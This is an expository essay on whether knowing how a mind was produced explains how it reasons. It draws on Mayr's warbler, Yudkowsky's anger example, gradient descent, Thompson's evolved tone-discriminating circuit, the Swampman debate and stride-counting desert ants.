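# Does knowing how a mind was produced explain how that mind reasons and investigates?

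## Two questions about a mind: what produced it and how it works

A mind's generating process is the selection, learning or training that produced it, and its working process is what happens inside it while it perceives, reasons or investigates. An animal's generating process includes natural selection, while an artificial neural network's is the training that set its internal numbers. Biologists were already drawing a similar distinction in the 1930s, between ultimate (or distal) and proximate causes. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers now use the distinction in a dispute over whether we can infer how a mind thinks from how it came about.

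### Why a warbler left New Hampshire

The best-known statement of the distinction comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four answers that he considered equally legitimate. First, the warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Second, its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain environmental signals; a screech owl nesting beside it lacks that constitution and stays all year. Third, the warbler's physiology responds to shortening days, so the bird was ready to migrate once daylight had dropped below a certain level. Fourth, a cold air mass with northerly winds passed over on 25 August, and the sudden drop in temperature triggered the departure of a bird that was already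 prepared.

Mayr counted the day length and the cold air, which acted on the bird's physiology, as proximate causes. He counted the lack of winter food and the genetic disposition as ultimate causes, which natural selection had built into the species over many thousands of generations. Functional biologists study proximate causes by experimenting on something to learn how it operates, while evolutionary biologists study ultimate causes by reconstructing the history of how it came to be there. Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, interprets the article as Mayr's attempt to define which questions belonged to evolutionary biology when molecular biology was booming after the discovery of DNA's structure.

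Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology arose because two people were answering different questions, and he took an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Then a researcher named Gudernatsch fed thyroid gland to tadpoles and found that legs grew at any age, even in the youngest animals, which cannot live on land. Loeb presented the experiment as incompatible with the older explanation, but in Mayr's view the two are compatible. The example also shows, though this was not Mayr's point, that a researcher could not infer the thyroid's role from the usefulness of legs on land. Gudernatsch found that role through an intervention, an experiment in which a researcher changes one internal part or one cue and observes what happens.

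### What lies between evolution and the act

In 1963 the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions. Two are ultimate in Mayr's sense, function (what the trait does for survival or reproduction) and phylogeny (the sequence of ancestral forms it came through). The other two are proximate, mechanism (how it works now) and ontogeny (how it develops in the individual). The function of vision, for example, is to find food and avoid danger. Its phylogeny explains why the vertebrate eye has a blind spot and the octopus eye doesn't. Its mechanism includes a lens that focuses light on the retina. During its ontogeny, neurons need stimulation by light to wire the eye to the brain.

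Taborsky (2014) thinks that the influence of the four questions rests partly on a misunderstanding, since Tinbergen offered his classification for practical use and did not present it as a logical division. Even so, the classification makes clear that an individual's whole development, including everything it has learned, comes between the evolution of its species and its current behavior. The terms "proximate" and "ultimate" easily hide this.

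Species differ in how much of their behaviour is inherited. Mayr compared two birds. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of foster parents, perhaps song sparrows, and seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. A gosling accepts as its parent the first moving object that it can follow after hatching. Both birds need to recognise their own kind, and ordinarily they do. The cowbird inherits something close to a template, while the goose inherits a capacity to acquire one. This is a simple case of underdetermination, in which different working processes satisfy the same selection criterion, meaning whatever the generating process rewards. Someone who knew only that young birds must find their own kind could not tell which arrangement a given species had.

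Development plays a very large part in producing the human mind. According to *Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011), neuroscientists have known since the 1980s that the brain is too complex for genes to specify its wiring in detail, so developmental processes do much of the wiring. An adult's way of weighing evidence therefore has at least two histories, that of the species and that of the person.

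Mayr knew about learning, as the goose example shows, but he classed it as a proximate cause and described it as the running of a genetic programme. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, argue that this classification obscures the role of development. They point out that migration suited Mayr's purpose because birds do not affect the seasons by migrating, so causes run only from environment to bird. In their diagram of his scheme, the bird's traits depend on its present genes and environment, and anything earlier affects those traits only through these two (philosophers call this screening off).

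Many traits have a more complicated history. A peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred such tails, and a peahen's preference depends partly on her experience while growing up. So development, which Mayr classed under "how", is part of why the tail exists. Earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil then exerts selection on their water-balance organs. Growing crops and keeping cattle favoured genes that help people digest starch and milk. *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2012) suggests that if human learning is open-ended, biological fitness leaves most of the design of languages or computers undetermined, and cultural evolution becomes a second historical process that explains why people have the skills they have. Evolutionary psychologists who think that natural selection shapes the content of learning as well as the capacity for it would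 treat culture as one more proximate mechanism.

Laland and colleagues accept Mayr's rule that explaining how a trait works does not compete with explaining why it exists. They reject what biologists often infer from the rule, that an explanation of why a trait exists can leave out development. In *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, a piece in The Philosophers' Magazine about a paper he wrote with Raphael Scholl, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replies that feedback between organism and environment is everywhere, so biologists cannot use its presence alone to decide when an explanation should include development. He would keep a "lean version" of the distinction and separate it from Mayr's assumption that variation arises equally in all directions. Selection explains the outcome when that assumption holds, but Pigliucci says it often does not, and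 then development helps to explain the outcome. Brown's example is the horse's single-toed hoof, which is due partly to selection and partly to the developmental mechanisms that allowed the neighbouring toes to shrink.

The two sides disagree less than it appears, since both keep the questions separate and both accept that development belongs in some evolutionary explanations. Neither states what this implies for inference. If development helps direct evolution, then knowing what selection favored is not enough to reconstruct a mind's history, let alone to infer from that history how the mind works now.

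### Anger and the toaster

Even if we knew a mind's full history, we could still confuse what produced an emotion with what a person feeling it is thinking. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this mistake with anger in *Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He says anger exists in human beings because angry ancestors had more children. People sometimes object that they are not thinking about children when somebody punches them in the nose. They are right, and the evolutionary claim never implied otherwise.

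Yudkowsky separates four things that the word "anger" can run together. There is the event, this particular fit of anger after this particular punch. There is the neural circuitry that makes such events possible. There are the genes that laid down the template for the circuitry. And there is the ancestral history that explains why those genes are present, which he describes as a statistical regularity: ancestors with the genes reproduced more often than ancestors without them. The event and the circuitry are in the angry person's head. The regularity is a fact about a great many dead people, and no scan of the brain could find it there. (Development belongs on this list too, between the genes and the circuitry.)

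It is a mistake to treat a fact about what produced a mind as a fact about how it works. "The evolutionary purpose of anger is to increase fitness" turns into "the purpose of anger is reproduction", and then into the idea that an angry person is trying, perhaps unconsciously, to reproduce. Yudkowsky uses the example of a toaster. Its designer intended it to make toast, but that intention is a fact about the designer, and the toaster will not change shape to fit a whole loaf. Organisms, he writes, are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". They run the machinery that selection left them, whether or not it still produces the result it was selected for. He gives the example of a couple who meet in a bar and go to a hotel. They are attracted by cues that once went with fertility and with the means to support children, but they use a condom and notice no conflict. If their minds worked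 by searching for ways to have descendants, their use of contraception would be hard to explain.

Mayr had drawn much the same distinction. He wrote that an individual with a programme, such as a migrating bird or a programmed computer, can act purposefully, but a historical process cannot. Natural selection is a historical process, so it has no purpose that animals could inherit. Any purposes an animal has must therefore be part of its present make-up, where an investigator can look for them.

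The argument shows only that it is invalid to infer a mind's goal from the criterion that selected it. A mind might still have that criterion as its goal for other reasons. Yudkowsky notes that no human brain explicitly represented the concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, reproductive success that also counts the offspring of relatives) until the twentieth century. Some brains do now, and a person could in principle decide to pursue inclusive fitness. Finding out whether anyone does would require studying that person's psychology, since the history of the species would not settle it.

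### Designers, training and the finished network

Artificial neural networks have the same two kinds of cause, except that people set up the generating process. A network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result goes to the next layer. For example, a network might take in the brightness of the points in a photograph and produce a score for "cat".

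The designers choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data, and the objective, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are. They do not choose the weights. These start at random values, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. It runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and works out for every weight how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

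new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, that multiplies its input, and a single training example in which the input 2 should give 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error at that point is −16, so with η at 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. More steps bring w close to 3. Training a large network repeats this process with billions of weights. After training, engineers usually freeze the weights, and the network computes its outputs without using the objective.

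Yudkowsky's separation applies fairly well to neural networks. The computation on a single input corresponds to the fit of anger, the trained weights correspond to the circuitry, and the long series of adjustments under a certain objective corresponds to the ancestral history. Training rewarded low error, but it does not follow that the network aims to keep its error low. This is also true when the objective is next-word prediction, the main task in the first stage of training a language model, in which the network guesses how a text continues.

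Genes, however, have no good counterpart in a neural network. Gradient descent changes the working parts directly, with no genome or period of development in between, so it resembles learning at least as much as it resembles evolution. It also uses more information than natural selection does, because it traces the error back through the network to each weight, whereas selection acts only on how whole organisms fare. These differences give some reason to expect that history and mechanism are more closely linked in networks than in animals, though they do not show how closely. A model that is trained further on its own outputs also helps to make the conditions that shape it, somewhat as the earthworm does.

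In the toy example, "multiply by 3" and "add 4" both turn 2 into 6, so a system following either rule would have no error on the training data. Given the input 10, the first rule produces 30 and the second produces 14. A second training example would eliminate one of the rules, and part of the disagreement about AI models is over how many rules a huge and varied body of data eliminates in this way. But even a system's answers to every possible input wouldn't show how it computes them. A machine can triple a number by adding three copies of it together, or by multiplying it by 4 and subtracting the original number, and its answers would be the same either way.

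In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes (tripling, in the toy case) and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. All three describe the finished system, so they are not another version of Mayr's distinction. They still help to locate the difficulty, because a selection criterion bears most directly on what a system computes, while someone who wants to know how a mind reasons usually wants to know the algorithm.

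### Four strengths of claim

"Its origin explains how it thinks" can mean several things, and people who dispute the sentence are often defending and attacking different ones. From the strongest to the weakest, the claims are:

1. Knowledge of the generating process fixes the working process. Anyone who understood the selection or training well enough could deduce how the mind reasons.
2. It narrows the candidates. Some working processes are ruled out and several remain.
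3. It suggests where to look. It supplies hypotheses, which may be false.
4. It only says why the thing exists. It accounts for there being a mind of this kind and leaves its workings entirely to other methods.

Mayr gave a reason to doubt that how something was produced determines how it works. He thought the theory of natural selection explains a great deal but cannot make reliable predictions. Breeders had repeatedly found that separate lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects. He also cited an experiment on competing flour beetles, which illustrates the difference between determining an outcome and making it likely, although it concerns populations and not minds. At 34°C and 70 per cent humidity, one species displaced the other in all 30 trials. At 29°C and the same humidity, it won 55 of 66, so knowing the conditions would have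 allowed a good but uncertain prediction.

Johan Bolhuis and Clive Wynne argued in a 2009 *Nature* article, which Cognition and Culture's *A debate in Nature on Darwin and the mind* quotes at length, that an evolutionary interpretation could at most provide clues to the mechanisms of cognition, and that researchers would have to check these clues by controlled experiments. *Evolution cannot explain how minds work* (2015) similarly says that evolutionary considerations can generate hypotheses about mechanisms, but that these may be false and always need testing. The primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed with Bolhuis and Wynne, replying that well into the twentieth century, psychologists without an evolutionary theory had underestimated animals because they set them arbitrary laboratory tasks unrelated to the problems the animals face in nature. This is a good argument that evolutionary clues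 are valuable, since a badly chosen task can completely hide an ability, but it does not show that researchers can do without the experiments.

The claims differ in what would count against them. A claim that a certain history rules out a certain mechanism is wrong if a mind with that history turns out to have the mechanism. A suggestion about where to look can fail once or twice and still be useful, so it can be judged only by how often it succeeds. It also matters whether one is predicting behaviour or the mechanism behind it. The teleological approach predicts how a system behaves from the problem it was selected or trained to solve. Someone who knew only that insects vanish from New Hampshire in winter could have used this approach to predict correctly that the warbler would leave before then, but not that the bird responds to the length of the day.

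## An evolved circuit whose designers did not know how it worked

The first case is an electronic circuit. Nobody would call it a mind, but it is a useful place to start because the man who set up the process that produced it knew every rule of that process and could go back to the circuit's ancestors. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an artificial version of natural selection to produce a circuit that distinguishes a low tone from a high one. By the end of the run the circuit did this perfectly, and Thompson did not know how. He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later studied it at length and explained most of it, but not the part that registers time.

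### Selecting circuits by their output

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small components called cells. A computer can set the cells' operations and connections by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Each cell could connect to its four neighbours and carry out a simple logical operation, such as giving a high voltage only when both of its inputs were high. Each cell's settings took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits, called the genotype, specified a whole circuit.

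The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches abruptly between high and low, at either 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) or 10 kHz. Thompson wanted the output to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The task would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the task.

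A genetic algorithm, a program that imitates breeding, selected the circuits. It began with 50 random bit strings, loaded each one into the real chip, and scored the resulting circuit. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. It spliced two parents together with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 random bits in each offspring.

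To score a circuit, the equipment fed it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five at each frequency, and added up the output voltage over each burst. A circuit did well if these totals differed greatly between the two tones:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

Here iₜ is the total for burst t. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could give the high voltage for either tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ (about 1/30,731 and 1/30,528) correct for a measurement quirk that gave a small score to useless circuits that only copied the input to the output. Without the constants, the population got stuck at such circuits.

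This formula is the entire selection criterion, and it refers only to the output voltage. Its details still mattered a great deal. Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, failed. He thought that selection could make progress only if the score rewarded very small improvements.

The best of the 50 random circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input, and by generation 1,100 it held an almost steady 5 volts for the lower tone while still copying the higher one. Later generations lost this behaviour, and for more than a thousand generations the best circuits produced waveforms that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the high output had moved from the lower tone to the higher one. The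 last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

The teleological approach works here, in that anyone who knew the fitness function could have predicted what a successful circuit would do with the two test tones. Thompson knew the fitness function and could read the finished circuit's complete wiring from its 1,800 bits, but he still could not say how the circuit worked.

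### Cells with no route to the output

The wiring had many feedback loops, in which a cell's output passes through other cells and returns to affect its own input. Engineers who design digital circuits allow such loops only under strict timing rules, which give every component time to settle at a clear 0 or 1. Thompson imposed no such rules. The voltages in a cell's transistors vary continuously, so cells in unregulated loops can behave in ways that a description in 0s and 1s leaves out.

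Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and found that about half of the cells were not on any of them. Then a program picked a cell at random, clamped it (held its output at a constant 0 or 1), and measured the circuit's fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Some effects were too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He concluded that the circuit needed only 32 cells to do the task.

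However, clamping certain other cells made the circuit work less well, although no path ran from them to the output. Clamping one of these had a severe effect even though no other cell used the result of its logical operation. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A designer's diagram would omit both, but the algorithm had tested circuits on a real chip, so selection could preserve any physical effect that raised the score.

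When Thompson and Layzell returned to the circuit, they reasoned that its input and output during normal operation would mostly reflect the demands of the task. To learn about the mechanism, they would have to probe inside the circuit or give it abnormal inputs. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew a logic diagram, which fell into three parts, A, B and C. In the diagram, whenever the input voltage is high, a cascade of gates breaks every loop in A and B. (An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, so it can stop a signal from going round.) A and B should therefore be static within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Part C, which supplies the output, has its own loop that can hold a constant value.

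Thompson and Layzell next tried single pulses. A square wave is a series of high-voltage pulses separated by gaps, and each pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. They found that the output changes only when a pulse ends, and that one pulse is enough. The output goes high after a short pulse and low after a long one, and it settles within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the gaps makes no difference. Selection had never required the circuit to respond to an isolated pulse, since all of the tests used continuous tones.

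These two findings are hard to reconcile. The output depends on how long the pulse lasted, yet according to the logic diagram nothing happens in the circuit during almost the entire pulse. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity that could be timing the pulse, as a clock would, and found none. Changing voltages consume power in this type of chip, but power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's outer pins, including at least one from every loop, and saw no activity. They also built a detector out of two cells to catch flickers too brief to observe from outside, and it detected none.

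They then tried to reproduce the circuit. A digital simulation confirmed that the loops fall silent within a few tens of nanoseconds, but the simulation never distinguished the pulses, no matter how they varied the delays and capacitances. They also built a version from separate small chips, which failed too. Both copies had the same logic as the original, so the failures suggested that the original retained the length of the pulse in some physical property missing from the logic diagram.

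They then turned to the circuit's history and retrieved the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and afterwards oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The mutations had added no new loop in which a hidden signal could circulate, which was further evidence that the circuit is inactive during the pulse.

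Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, A begins to oscillate, and how it oscillates in the first 100 nanoseconds depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. The delays along the connections from A to B and C are crucial, and the unconnected cells lie on or beside those connections, where they slightly alter the delays. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated all of this.

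They could not explain what makes part A start differently after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out continuing activity, heat from the circuit itself, and metastability (a gate hovering between 0 and 1). One guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that knowing how something was produced is enough to determine how it works. It is weaker evidence against the claim that this knowledge narrows the possibilities, because Thompson had deliberately removed the usual design restrictions. If he had supplied a clock and allowed only conventional digital designs, anyone who knew this would also have known that a logic diagram could explain the resulting circuit. How much a mechanism's history reveals about it depends on which designs the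 process ruled out for reasons other than failing at the task.

Some facts about the history are also more useful than others. At the crucial stage, the circuit's ancestor helped Thompson and Layzell, but the fitness function and the mutation rate did not. The ancestor was useful because they could load it into the chip and experiment on it, and because a mechanism may be easier to see before selection has refined it. Researchers use neural network checkpoints in much the same way.

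### What history adds to a complete description

Thompson and Layzell needed the ancestor because they did not know enough about the circuit in front of them. There is a general argument that with complete knowledge of the circuit they would not have needed its history at all. It is the screening-off argument:

1. The present physical state of a system, together with the inputs it receives from now on, settles what it does next. (If nature involves chance, they settle the probabilities.)
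2. A step of reasoning is something that a physical system does.
3. Therefore two systems in the same state, receiving the same inputs, go through the same steps whatever their pasts.
4. Therefore someone who knew the state and the inputs completely, and could work out their consequences, would learn nothing more about the next step from the system's history.

In terms of probability:

P(next step | state, inputs, history) = P(next step | state, inputs)

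According to the argument, the past affects the next step only through the traces it has left. This is consistent with history having produced the present state. Someone who believes in an immaterial mind would reject the second premise, but most philosophers in this debate accept it.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Swampman has no ancestors and no childhood, so if he and Davidson would still do the same things in the same circumstances, knowing their pasts cannot improve a prediction made from their present states.

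Thompson's circuit shows that "same state" has to cover the physical details of the chip, including its temperature. The same 1,800 bits worked less well on a second chip of the same model. Even when Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the original chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Heating the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. Two circuits with the same logic diagram can therefore behave differently, so the diagram is too coarse a description to screen off history.

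An engineer who has only the diagram would benefit from knowing which chip the circuit evolved on, because she could then predict where it would work best. It would also help her to know that the temperature varied over about ten degrees during the run, because the circuit works perfectly across that range. She would need neither fact if she could measure every relevant delay and capacitance. Nobody has such complete measurements of a brain, so a person's history can still be good evidence about the unmeasured parts of the brain's state. The argument is valid, but in practice it seldom justifies ignoring the past.

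Artificial neural networks come closer to the ideal case, because engineers can copy a network's weights exactly. But engineers can have the weights without understanding them, just as Thompson had every bit of his circuit's configuration from the start without knowing how the circuit worked.

### Would the duplicate be thinking?

Davidson thought that Swampman, his replica, could not recognise his friends, since it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts and meant nothing by its sounds. He did not invent it to show that history is irrelevant. Ruth Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on the missing evolutionary history. If they are right, the third step of the screening-off argument is doubtful, because Swampman does not reason at all.

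Much depends on what a function is. On the historical account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that caused selection to preserve them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. On the causal-role account, which the philosopher Robert Cummins developed in 1975, a part's function is what it now contributes to some activity of the whole system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an advantage of the historical account is that it allows for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. If a part's functions were only what it is currently disposed to do, secreting melatonin would not be a function of the damaged gland, and its failure to do so would not be a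 malfunction.

Thompson knew his circuit's historical function before the circuit existed because he had chosen it, but he and Layzell had to discover the causal roles of its parts by experiment. They also warned that an evolved system may not divide into parts with separate roles. In that case, even a successful analysis would not look like an engineer's description of a machine.

The philosopher Fred Dretske applied the historical account to thought. He proposed that an inner state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it acquires this function through selection or learning. To weaken the intuition that a duplicate must have thoughts, he imagined a freak storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel. The needle of the replica's "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of petrol in the tank. Nothing designed or selected the gauge to measure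 petrol, so Dretske thought there was no basis for saying that it fails to work, even if we are tempted to call it broken. He suggested that our intuitions about Swampman may need the same correction.

Millikan has a separate argument about reference, the relation between a thought and the thing it is about. She argues that Swampman's thoughts don't concern Davidson's wife merely because he is disposed to react to her in the right ways. He would sometimes mistake her sister for her, and he would fail to recognise her in a good enough disguise. To count those cases as errors, one has to say which conditions are normal for recognising her, and Millikan argues that nothing about a person's present dispositions can settle this. Millikan herself, for example, learned to distinguish beeches from elms by sight in reasonable light at some distance, and that training is part of what makes those conditions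 normal for her. Swampman has had no training, so there are no normal conditions for him.

A defender of the screening-off argument can answer that all of this concerns what Swampman's inner states are about and what his organs are for, and leaves open how one state leads to the next. Millikan grants the facts this answer needs. She says that when Swampman is created, his inner nature is exactly like Davidson's, and that one could successfully infer either one's observable properties from the other's. If someone asks each of them to multiply 17 by 6, the same neurons fire in the same order and they make the same sounds. The argument's third step needs only a small change of wording, from "the same steps of reasoning" to "the same internal steps". The prediction does not depend on whether we call those steps reasoning.

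But this answer gives up the standard needed to call something a mistake, and people who study reasoning want to explain mistakes as well as sequences of events. On Millikan's view, nothing determines whether Swampman uses his brain correctly, and nothing he thinks is true or false. Some philosophers reply that science should classify things by their causal powers alone, in which case Swampman's kidneys are kidneys and his beliefs are beliefs. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry points out that this rule would also exclude the failed kidneys of people on dialysis. Biologists classify organs partly by descent, with good reason.

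Even so, philosophers have not settled whether the standard must come from history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bence Nanay takes a trait's function to be whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. On that view, Swampman can have functions, and therefore thoughts, from his first moment. Critics have attacked Nanay's theory heavily, but it is a rival to the account of function on which the objection to Swampman's thoughts depends. The claim about his internal steps doesn't depend on that disputed account.

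Even if the historical account is correct, we cannot tell from the record of selection alone whether the high output of Thompson's circuit represents "the tone is 10 kHz" or "the last pulse was short", because high frequency and short pulses went together in every test during the run. Philosophers argue over the same problem in the case of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Karen Neander argues that selection can favour a sensitivity only if the animal has it, and the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. Likewise, Thompson and Layzell found by feeding the circuit single pulses that it responds to the length of a pulse and not to the length of a gap. On Neander's version of the historical account, an investigator therefore has to study how the circuit works even to find out what it was selected to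 detect.

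## How a desert ant finds its nest, and why a small bird feeds a cuckoo

Thompson knew every rule of the process that produced his circuit. Biologists have no such record for an animal, but they can often work out what problem its ancestors had to solve. A forager of the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*, for example, leaves its nest in the flat North African desert and wanders, sometimes for more than 100 metres, until it finds food. It then runs straight back to the nest instead of retracing its winding path. Selection would favour this because an ant that took the long way home would spend more time in the heat and collect less food. But much of this desert has no landmarks, so the ant must somehow keep track of where it is, and we cannot tell how from the advantage of a short return.

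### A running sum

The ant's method is path integration, a running sum of the distances and directions that make up its journey. Suppose an ant walks four straight stretches on its way to a crumb:

| Stretch walked | Metres east of the nest | Metres north of the nest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m east | 7 | 0 |
| 12 m north | 7 | 12 |
| 4 m west | 3 | 12 |
| 8 m south | 3 | 4 |

It has walked 31 metres, but the straight line home is only √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres long and points roughly south-west. Real ants do not keep to the compass points, but the same sum works for any path:

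total east = sum of dᵢ × sin θᵢ

total north = sum of dᵢ × cos θᵢ

Here dᵢ is the length of a stretch and θᵢ is its direction, measured clockwise from north. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes the ants' version of this sum as only approximately trigonometric.

The ants get their directions from the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. How they measure distance remained a puzzle for much longer, partly because the sum works in any unit. If an ant's gauge reads a fifth too high on every stretch, both totals are a fifth too high, so the direction home is still correct. The ant will also stop in the right place if the gauge makes the same error on the way back. Energy used, time spent walking, ground passing beneath the eyes and steps taken all increase with distance. Under ordinary conditions, a gauge based on any of them could bring an ant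 home, so this is another case of underdetermination.

In 1952 Heran and Wanke proposed that honeybees judge distance by the energy they spend in flight. There is some reason to doubt that ants use the same method, because a forager goes out empty and comes back with a load. Experiments supported this doubt by showing that ants judge distance accurately whatever they are carrying.

Another candidate was visual flow, the movement of the scene across the eyes. Honeybees use it, but it matters little to a walking *Cataglyphis*. The ants judge distance correctly in complete darkness and when experimenters cover the lower halves of their eyes. Ronacher and Wehner altered what ants saw beneath them so that an ant relying on flow alone would have walked 26 metres instead of 10. The ants walked 11.24 metres. Bees and ants are related and both have to find their way back to a nest, but nobody could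 have told from this shared need that they measure distance differently.

*Cataglyphis* also walks at a nearly constant speed, so it could have measured distance with an internal timer. The last remaining idea, and the oldest, was Piéron's 1904 suggestion that ants keep track of their own leg movements. A century later, nobody had tested it.

### Ants on stilts

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the idea by changing the length of the ants' legs. They trained ants to walk along a straight 10-metre channel from the nest to a feeder, and caught them there. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, and cut other ants' legs halfway along the shin, leaving stumps. Once an altered ant had picked up a piece of food, a sign that it was ready to go home, the researchers put it in a second channel parallel to the first.

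An ant that has covered what it takes to be the distance home turns round abruptly and starts to pace back and forth in search of the nest. The researchers used the median of its first six turning points as its estimate of where the nest was. If ants go by their strides, an ant should take as many on the way home as it took on the way out, so that:

distance home = 10 m × (new stride length ÷ old stride length)

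The ants on stilts should therefore overshoot and those on stumps should stop early. These were the median distances, with 25 ants in each condition:

| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Retest, with the same legs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | |

For the retest, the researchers put the altered ants back in the nest, and over the following days the ants returned to the feeder. This time they had walked out on their stilts or stumps too, and they searched for the nest in almost exactly the right place. The first result was therefore not due to injury or confusion, since an ant with stumps could walk the full 10 metres and did so when its outward strides had also been short.

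The experiment is also evidence against the idea that ants measure distance by timing their walk. Normal ants walked at 0.31 metres per second, so the outward journey would have taken them about 32 seconds. Ants on stilts were slightly slower, at 0.29 metres per second, so if they had relied on a timer, they would have stopped after about 9.4 metres. Instead, they walked more than 50% farther than that.

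Visual flow is harder to exclude on this evidence, because it would produce errors in the same directions. Stilts raise an ant's eyes, so the ground seems to pass more slowly, and an ant relying on flow would walk too far. The researchers therefore painted the channel walls plain grey and covered the floor with sand too fine for the ant's eye to resolve. The case against flow depends more on these precautions and the earlier experiments than on the stilts.

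The stride hypothesis predicts the direction of the ants' errors better than their size. When the researchers filmed other ants with a high-speed camera, stilts lengthened the stride by only 14 per cent, from 13.0 to 14.8 millimetres. By the formula above, ants with that stride should have walked about 11.4 metres. Speed may explain part of the gap between this figure and the distance the ants on stilts actually walked, because ants take longer strides when they walk faster, and the weight of the glue and bristles slowed the ants on stilts. In a follow-up the next year, the same researchers compared strides at an equal rate of 20 per second, which is the right comparison if the ant's gauge already allows for the usual link between stride rate and stride length. At that rate, stilts lengthened the stride by 31.5 per cent and stumps shortened it by 27.7 per cent, but the distances walked changed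 by 50 and 43.6 per cent. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Visual flow would change the distances in the right direction, but earlier measurements suggest that its effect is too small.

Biologists now usually call the gauge a stride integrator, since it depends on the length of the strides as well as their number. The follow-up left open whether it uses sense organs in the legs or a copy of the nerve signals that drive them. Either would produce the results with stilts and stumps, so the behavioural experiment showed that the gauge depends on strides but not how it registers them.

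### A second gauge

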